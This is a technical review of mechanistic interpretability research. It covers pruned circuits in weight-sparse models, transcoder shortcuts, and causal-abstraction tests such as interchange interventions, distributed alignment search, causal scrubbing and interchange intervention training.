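In the whole network, the name has no effect on "is". Removing B produces a network in which the name does affect "is", and a search through thousands of nodes can choose from many combinations of nodes that create this kind of effect.

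Checking whether the full network can do the task would expose the nonsense circuit, but it doesn't help with Drori's other examples, which come from tasks that make sense. One model chooses "he" or "she" using an attention head that attends from the last word back to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly to names and barely to other words. Someone studying the circuit would miss how the full network finds the name.

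Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One responded positively to male names in the full network but negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The most worrying result concerns sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged ___", where the answer is "him". Two rules give this answer. One matches the pronoun to the gender of the first name, and the other picks the opposite gender to the second name. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. If Peter urges Leo, the first rule gives "him" but the second gives "her".

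Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starts, using only sentences with one male and one female name. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs, but many of these circuits had learned only the second rule and got almost every same-gender sentence wrong. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that rule. Including same-gender sentences in the pruning data would have excluded the rule, but a researcher would have to think of the rule first to know to include them.

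Normalisation is another reason a pruned circuit can mislead. The last step before the model scores possible words rescales the activations to a standard size. With most nodes switched off, the activations are smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what remains, and a few nodes that carry a small part of the evidence can look decisive. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to same-gender sentences in a larger model, but worse in a smaller one.

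Drori mostly switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's method of setting them to their average values. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. The experiments therefore don't show how often OpenAI's own circuits are wrong. Drori also stresses that the flaw lies in the pruning method, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising.

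### Removing parts at random, or as harmfully as possible

One remedy is to test the circuit under different ways of removing the nodes outside it, instead of a single convenient one chosen during the search. If those nodes don't matter, removing any subset of them, partly or completely, should leave the output unchanged.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a test of this kind for methods that split a network's weights into components. It describes training a second model to estimate how important each component is for a given input. A component with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and the output should still match the original network's.

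In the example above, the claim that B doesn't matter would fail this test. The score for "is" after a male name is 0 with B at full strength, +1 with B at half strength and +2 with B removed.

Researchers can choose the strengths at random or search for the combination that does the most damage. An unrestricted search might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so some researchers apply the same combination to every input in a batch.

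Drori proposes building a faithfulness test into pruning and then repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models. Without that test, the 16-fold figure measures how small a circuit can be and still do the task, but the part of the network that normally does the task may be larger.

### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single non-zero weights in sparse models instead of searching for circuits. They tested whether a short description could capture when each weight matters.

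They first set the weight to zero and recorded the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 short Python functions that might describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function was true, and then only where it was false.

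Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only on tokens where the function is true lowers the loss by 9 units, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss by 1 unit, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.9. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens.

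The share of weights that pass depends heavily on how strict the test is:

| Model | Same text used to write the function | One new sample of text | Robust over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

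A weight counts as robust only if its average score over the ten samples passes the threshold and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. All percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero.

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, and it doesn't depend on the pruning method that Drori criticised. Part of the gap may arise because weights in dense models tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to measure. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found a gap when they compared sparse and dense models' weights with effects of similar size.

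Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a role that a short function of nearby tokens can't express. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, although the ranking of the four models stays the same.

A description that passes specifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes. It can still reveal details of what a neuron responds to. One neuron in OpenAI's model seems to just detect numbers, but some of its nine input weights respond to one-digit numbers, some to two-digit numbers and some to three-digit numbers.

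### From sparse models to dense ones

Almost everyone uses dense models, so Gao and colleagues also tried to make a sparse model explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before each attention or neuron block. Training rewards translating accurately and preserving the dense model's predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

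A researcher can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. The researchers changed the sparse model's "which quote" signal to indicate a single quote, and after translation the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon showed a weaker effect.

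Both tests used small models with four layers. They show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that controls the behaviour, but the dense model might still compute that behaviour through a different circuit. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridges only on a narrow and important range of behaviour, such as deception, to save compute.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the dense model's weights instead. They replace each matrix *W* with an approximate product *AB*, where most entries of *A* and *B* are zero. This creates new units between *A* and *B*, each connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs. After replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small and adjusting the remaining values, they reached a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch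 with about the same number of non-zero weights.

The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch, not counting the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2. The study also found that on two of four tasks, removing the sparse model's circuit barely harmed performance or even improved it, so the circuit wasn't necessary. The study is a weak test of OpenAI's results, because nearly a third of the weights were non-zero and the researchers selected nodes by a different method.

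Dense models may not need converting. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 of its roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly when the other neurons were held at their averages. Neuron circuits were as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features and needed no extra training.

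Earlier studies made neurons look worse partly because they measured the output of a whole block of neurons, after a matrix had mixed the neurons together. Using the activations just before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers attribute this to a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately at that point, which favours features that line up with individual neurons. They also used a better method of estimating each neuron's influence.

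They then asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested.

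However, a circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. In the agreement task, reproducing just over 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most influential neurons, while the quote circuit has only nine connections. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that sparse weights still offer something that a good choice of neurons does not. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

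The circuits may also share some of the weaknesses Drori found, since freezing most of a network can remove effects that normally cancel out. The risk is probably smaller here, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated influence rather than searching for the best-scoring combination.

### When a simpler explanation skips a step

Transcoders, another tool for finding circuits in dense models, can go wrong in a similar way. A transcoder replaces a block of neurons. It learns to predict the block's output from its input through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers trace connections between these features and assume that the original network works the same way. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, had already shown that a transcoder can give the right outputs through a different mechanism from the original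 network's, using the example of a small network that computes absolute values.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to every later layer. This avoids listing the same feature again at each layer, but it also lets the transcoder skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a hand-built network whose algorithm is known. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer computes

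e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The same is true of *g* and *h* for the other pair. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the features each recognised one of the four inputs whose answer is yes and wrote the answer directly, so the transcoder had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. In the real network, the second layer works out the answer from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and cutting the link between the layers breaks the calculation.

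The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Each feature has a vector of output weights for every layer it writes to, and the usual penalty depends on the length of all these vectors joined together. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of two layers, the joint length is √2, or about 1.41. Two separate features, each writing with length 1 to one layer, have a total length of 2. With nine layers, the total is 3 for one shared feature and 9 for separate features. Extending an early feature therefore increases the penalty less than adding the later feature that the network actually uses.

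Results from real language models fit this explanation. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the predicted word came from the first two layers.

The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT software licence. In the cross-layer transcoder, the model appeared to have memorised the text. The separate transcoders showed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features specific to "sell". Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The general features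 are therefore probably real, and the cross-layer transcoder probably failed to capture them. But nobody knows Gemma's true algorithm, and the researchers acknowledge that the memorisation account could be correct.

Their preferred fix is to penalise the output weights for each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers adds a penalty of 9 instead of 3. They had not tested this when they published. Another researcher tried it informally on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in how the active features were distributed across layers.

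## How can a causal claim about a network's insides be tested?

A transcoder can reproduce every output of a network while computing them differently, so matching outputs can't show how the network works. Changing something inside the network is more informative, provided the explanation predicts the effect. Researchers make these predictions exact by writing both the explanation and the network as structural causal models.

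A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the values of other variables. A neural network fits this description. Its neurons are the variables, and its weights and activation functions supply the rules. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which is an advantage over studying brains or economies.

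### Observing a value and setting it

To set a variable, a researcher replaces the rule that computes it with a constant and lets everything downstream recalculate. This can give a very different result from observing cases where the variable happens to take that value.

Suppose a chatbot replies in the language of the prompt, and half of its prompts are in French. Neurons A and B both output 1 for French prompts and 0 for all others, but only A connects to the part of the network that determines the language of the reply.

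| | Replies in French |
|---|---|
| Prompts where B happens to be 1 | 100% |
| All prompts, with B set to 1 | 50% |
| All prompts, with A set to 1 | 100% |

A probe would read the language perfectly from either neuron, so only setting the neurons' values reveals that the network uses A and ignores B. Ablating A would show that it matters, but not what it represents.

### Copying a value from one run into another

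Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. The simple model is

S = x + y, output = S + z.

The researcher also has to say where S is, for example in a particular group of neurons. An interchange intervention tests both claims together. The researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the activations of that group, then runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), with the recorded activations copied into the same group. In the simple model, S is 9 for the source and z is 3 for the base, so the output should change from 6 to 12.

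An output of 12 would be encouraging but not conclusive, as the first column of results shows.

| What the group of neurons holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Each number in the first source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so copying the sum of any two numbers raises the output by 6. With the second source, copying x + y gives a different output from copying y + z. A single pair of inputs may therefore fail to show which sum was copied, so a serious test uses many pairs.

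If the simple model's predictions are right for every permitted intervention, it is a causal abstraction of the network. Let *L* be the network, *H* the simple model and *τ* the translation from the network's activations to the simple model's variables. For every input *x* and intervention *i*,

τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple model must match translating first and then intervening on the simple model. Barbiero and colleagues' definition of interpretability has the same form but compares only answers, while this condition also covers what happens when someone changes the network's internals. The translation can ignore some neurons, merge others into a single variable, and treat many different activations as the same value.

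Trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of interchange interventions for which the network gives the output the simple model predicts. An accuracy of 70% means the simple model was wrong about three in ten of the interventions tested.

Whether 70% is a good score depends on the task. If the answer is yes or no and half of the swaps should leave it unchanged, copying neurons that do nothing already scores 50%. In the addition task, where swaps almost always change the answer, copying such neurons would score close to zero. An average can also hide systematic failures. For example, a network might follow the simple model only when x + y is below 10. Even a perfect score is evidence only about internal values that some real input produces.

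### Searching for the right direction

Early tests of this kind assumed that each variable had its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can make a correct explanation look wrong. Their example is a tiny network that answers yes only if two inputs are both 1. It has two neurons, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

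h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If h₁ held the first input, copying its value from the source run into the base run should change the answer to yes. The copied value is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the answer is still no.

If we rotate the pair of activations back by 20 degrees before copying, the first coordinate is exactly x₁. Copying it from the source changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs yes. The network stores the first input in a direction that matches neither neuron.

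Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. The researcher proposes a simple model and decides how many dimensions each of its variables may occupy. An algorithm then adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after each swap match the simple model's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed; adjusting them instead is called interchange intervention training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

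In the main experiment, a small network saw four objects and judged whether the first pair and the second pair had the same relation. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. It is no for (A, B, C, C). The researchers compared three simple models that all solve the task but store different things along the way. These are the interchange accuracies for a network with 16 neurons per layer, where 50% is chance:

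| What the simple model stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The network appears to compute in its first layer whether each pair matches. Without a rotation, the best alignment the researchers found between neurons and variables scored only 73%. The scores are somewhat inflated, because they come from the data used to learn the rotation and each is the best of three attempts.

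Even with a perfect score, researchers can misread what a variable means. In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". The search found directions that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with 100% accuracy. But by searching within those directions, the researchers could change the identity of one word alone, with 97–98% accuracy. BERT had stored the two words separately, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same check on the first network scored 51%, so that network seemed to store the relation itself.

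Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks, whose answers were no better than guessing. Interchange accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. They took these results as reassurance that the method can't create new behaviour. The rise is also an early sign that a high score may partly reflect the power of the search.

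### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

An interchange intervention changes one or a few variables and leaves the rest of the network as it was. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes many replacements at once, but only ones that should have no effect if the explanation is right.

According to the explanation being tested, one group of neurons in the addition network holds x + y, another holds z, and the others don't matter. For the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher fills the first group with its activations from (0, 3, 8), where x + y is also 3, and the second with its activations from (7, 7, 3), where z is also 3. All other neurons get their activations from randomly chosen inputs. If the explanation is right, the output should still be 6. If the first group held only x, while y travelled through neurons that supposedly don't matter, the output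 would be 0 plus a random value of y plus 3.

The usual score is the share of the network's performance that remains after scrubbing. Suppose the loss is normally 0.1, rises to 2.1 when the outputs are shuffled between inputs, and is 0.5 after scrubbing. The score is then (2.1 − 0.5)/(2.1 − 0.1) = 80%.

Replacing activations with random ones is a harder test than replacing them with averages (as OpenAI did for the circuits that Drori's replication calls into question), because averaging removes variation that might have disturbed the output. But a vague explanation can easily pass scrubbing. If someone claims only that a layer holds "the whole input", scrubbing can replace the layer's activations only with those from an identical input, so the output doesn't change and the score is 100%. A high score is only good evidence for an explanation if the explanation is also specific.

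### When the map does the computing

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any translation between the network and the simple model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction of this kind, nearly any algorithm for a task fits nearly any network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

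- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. Every input has its own activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can label the activations for (1, 2, 3) as "S = 3". When a researcher changes the label to "S = 9", the map can send the result to any activations that make the network output 12. The intervention produces exactly the predicted output even if the network never calculates x + y, because the map has done the addition.

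Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of objects, using a reversible neural network as the map. Accuracy no longer dropped in later layers, so the conclusion that the first layer was special depended on using a linear map. On untrained networks, the most complex maps scored above 80%.

The researchers then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave the milk to", where the next word should be "Ann". The simple model stores one fact, whether the names reappear in the same order or the reverse. Only the larger language models learned the task, yet the non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the start.

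The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. None of the learned maps did better than about 50% for the simple model that stores the first object, probably because they were too small. More importantly, the non-linear map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that has picked up a real mechanism for tracking names should also work for new ones. Held-out sentences with familiar names did not expose the problem, so the test data have to differ from the training data in a way that makes memorisation insufficient.

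The other obvious remedy is to restrict the map. If networks store features as directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, a linear map is enough to find them and is much less able to solve the task itself. The linear map's accuracy on the Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as it should if the map is reading the network. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have solved part of the task itself. There is also growing evidence that networks store some features non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but say they can't formally justify this.

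Untrained networks can also serve as a control for maps, as random labels do for probes. A map's score of 95% on a trained network is good evidence if the same kind of map scores 50% on an untrained copy, but almost no evidence if it scores 94% there.

### Many explanations that all pass

Even rotations allow explanations that contradict each other. Suppose a layer holds x, y and z in three separate neurons, and the next layer adds them in a single step. Rotating the first two neurons by 45 degrees gives one direction proportional to x + y and another proportional to x − y. Copying the value along the first direction from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) changes x + y from 3 to 9 and leaves x − y at −1. The neurons become (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as the simple model predicts.

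This works for every pair of inputs, so the claim that the network adds x and y first has an interchange accuracy of 100%. The claims that it adds y and z first, or x and z first, also score 100%, although the network does none of the three. A further test is to copy only the first neuron, which gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 and shows that x is still stored separately. Much the same check revealed the two words in BERT.

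In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

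The researchers first looked for circuits that could do the task alone and found 85 that made no mistakes. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to each circuit's neurons. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for matches. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Some of the circuits probably differ only by a neuron that hardly matters, which would mean the totals overstate the problem, but this doesn't explain the disagreement between algorithms.

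These networks are tiny, and most had a single simple task. Training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number did not clearly fall further beyond four tasks. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. It is unknown whether large language models, which must use the same neurons for many tasks, allow fewer alternative explanations.

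One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Makelov and colleagues had earlier warned that interventions on a chosen direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, creating an "interpretability illusion". The developers of distributed alignment search replied partly that their explanations still allowed people to predict and control the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain.

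That comparison works well for explanations at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving anything out.

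It also matters whether the competing explanations predict different results for some change to the network, because someone can then make that change and see which is right. If two explanations predict the same results for every possible change, choosing between them makes no practical difference.

### Choosing the intervention that settles it

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. It starts with all the candidate explanations that fit the observed data. It then finds an intervention on which at least two candidates disagree, carries it out, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. In the addition example, the procedure would skip the source (4, 5, 6) and use (4, 5, 9). It stops when the remaining candidates agree about every intervention up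 to a chosen cost. If the true explanation was among the original candidates, the remaining ones are all guaranteed to be right about those interventions.

No amount of ordinary data can provide this guarantee. The researchers used images of three coloured digits, where the first digit determines which of the other two matters. If the first digit is below 5, the network must say whether the left one of the other two is 5 or more. Otherwise, it must say whether the right one is. In the training images, high digits were reddish and low digits greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks were wrong 26% of the time, because they had learned to use the colours.

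The researchers then applied the procedure to 18 networks built so that a single known neuron held the network's reading of each digit. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to reach a guarantee. With a change from fully green to fully red counted as 1, the changes to the digits totalled 4.0 on average, compared with 33.9 for interventions chosen at random. In the networks that the candidate explanations could describe, the true explanation was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every guarantee for those images was correct.

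In three of the other networks, information about the first digit bypassed the neuron that was supposed to hold it, so setting that neuron had no effect. All the candidates predicted that it would have one. The procedure tests only interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ, so it did not detect the error. When the researchers allowed larger changes, including changes to that neuron, 97% of the runs ended with a false guarantee. Adding 20 random interventions exposed 69% of these. Random tests are therefore worth keeping even though they are inefficient, because they can reveal a mistake that all the candidates share.

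An ordinary network doesn't have one known neuron for each concept. Researchers would first have to learn which parts of the network represent each concept, and the guarantee would then depend on that mapping.

### Recognising an algorithm without naming it

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to identify that algorithm. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This avoids choosing between explanations that differ only in how they are described.

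One method creates variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. If two networks use different algorithms, each network's internal activations should resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they use the same algorithm, neither the variants nor the other network should be consistently closer. The score is 0 when the variants are always closer and 1 when they are closer only half the time.

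The researchers first tested this on a task with known answers, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built networks by hand to use six methods, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks that used the same method had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the score also reflected how closely the methods were related.

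They then used the task of predicting who receives an object, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. By this measure, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters uses the same algorithm as the one with 2.8 billion. If this holds up more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply their explanation to a larger one.

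A few pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. Their similarity measure is linear, so it could miss a resemblance that only a non-linear map would reveal. The method also requires knowing which parts of a network are safe to alter. For the language models, that information came from the circuits in the earlier studies, so any mistakes in those circuits would affect the comparison.

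## Can a chosen causal structure be trained into a network?

When interchange interventions show that a network doesn't follow a simple causal model, researchers usually look for a better causal model. They can also keep the original one and train the network to fit it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training.

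### Training on swapped activations

The researcher writes a causal model that solves the task and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick a base input and a source input.
2. Swap one variable's value from the source into the causal model's run on the base, and record the answer.
3. Make the matching swap between two runs of the network, and record the output.
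4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the causal model's answer.

For a variable V assigned to a part Π(V), the loss is

Σ_{b,s} Loss( C_{V←s}(b), N_{Π(V)←s}(b) ),

where C_{V←s}(b) is the causal model's answer for base *b* with V taken from source *s*, and N_{Π(V)←s}(b) is the network's output after the matching swap. Developers can add this to the ordinary task loss. Both runs contribute to the output, so each step adjusts the weights that come before the swap twice, once for the base and once for the source.

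If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of that one variable. In practice, training covers only a sample of pairs and the loss stays above zero.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that answers yes only if two inputs are both 1:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

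The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The causal model assigns the first input to h₁ and the second to h₂. Copying h₁ from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) should produce a yes, but the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, which is below the threshold. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the interchange accuracy is 81%. A single training step raises the two large weights to 0.50 and 0.55, lowers the threshold to 0.95, and slightly changes the output weights. All 32 swaps then succeed, and the outputs for ordinary inputs stay the same.

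### Results on three tasks

In the first experiment, an image network was given four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions. For example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The test images contained the missing cases.

| Training | Correct answers on test images | Interchange accuracy on test images |
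|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Also predicting each digit from its quadrant | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, with quadrants of images rearranged | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange interventions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange interventions and predicting digits | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange interventions within the same quadrant only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The full method also copies activations between quadrants, so it can put a 2 from the bottom left into the top right, where the network has never seen one. The last row shows that the method fails without these swaps, so the improvement depends on them. The crucial information is that the four digits are the same kind of thing, and rearranging the images supplies most of it without any change to the network's internals.

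The high interchange accuracy also does not establish that the assigned activations encode the digits' identities, which are the causal model's variables. The activations come from a very early layer, which probably holds something closer to a picture of each digit, and copying a picture of a 2 has the same effect on the answer as copying the fact that it is a 2.

In the second experiment, a network had to turn commands about coloured shapes into moves on a grid. The causal model's variables were the target's size, colour and shape, and its distance from the agent. Training the network with interchange interventions and to predict these variables raised accuracy from 56% to 80% on commands about yellow squares, which were absent from training, and from 42% to 75% on small cylinders. Accuracy remained low for targets in a new direction (15%, up from 0%) and for longer routes (26%, up from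 6%). Interchange accuracy on those two tests was only 12% and 8%, so the causal model still described the network poorly in those cases.

The third experiment gives the clearest evidence that the method does more than improve accuracy. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, using a causal model with one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. When this variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later, BERT reached almost 100% accuracy and almost 100% interchange accuracy. Training on recombined sentences also gave perfect accuracy, but very low interchange accuracy. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate when only one follows the causal model in the assigned place, though the other may compute the same relation somewhere else.

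### When the supplied model is wrong or incomplete

A causal model can be correct even if it differs from the algorithm a network would have learned by itself. A network can add three numbers by computing x + y first or y + z first, and it can be trained to use either order. Problems arise when the causal model gives wrong answers. Suppose it leaves out z and answers 3 for the input (1, 2, 3). If the base and the source are both (1, 2, 3), the swap changes nothing. The intervention loss then pulls the network's output towards 3 while the task loss pulls it towards 6, so training has to compromise between them.

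This matters most where the causal model is an approximation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used an amended physiological simulator as the causal model for predicting blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. After swaps, the network's predictions differed from the simulator's by about 1.2 to 2.2 mg/dL on average. The network could agree this closely with the simulator even if the simulator were wrong about the patient.

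A researcher can also assign a correct causal model to the wrong layers of a network, because the model does not specify which layers to use. BERT did worse when the variable was assigned to its first few layers, and the image network did not benefit from assignments near its output.

An incomplete assignment of causal variables to neurons can pass every swap in training. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the causal model assigns the whole calculation to neuron A. Two other neurons, B and C, output x and −x, and the network adds all three outputs. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, copying A's value from the source run gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as predicted. But copying B's value gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the answer should stay at 5. Training doesn't correct this error because it never copies B.

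*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in small transformers. Networks with perfect interchange accuracy still had unassigned parts that strongly affected their outputs. A stricter version of the method, which also swaps the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the answer, largely removed their effect. Setting these parts to zero could still alter the output, because the penalty allows a part to contribute a constant.

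The stricter method is useful even if nobody trains large models with it, because it produces networks with known circuits, which researchers can use to test circuit-finding tools. In tests on 16 such networks, a tool that checks connections by intervening on them beat one that, like OpenAI's pruning, learns a switch for each node. However, the networks had unusually small gradients, which may have put the second tool at a disadvantage. They were also tiny, and each implemented only one algorithm.

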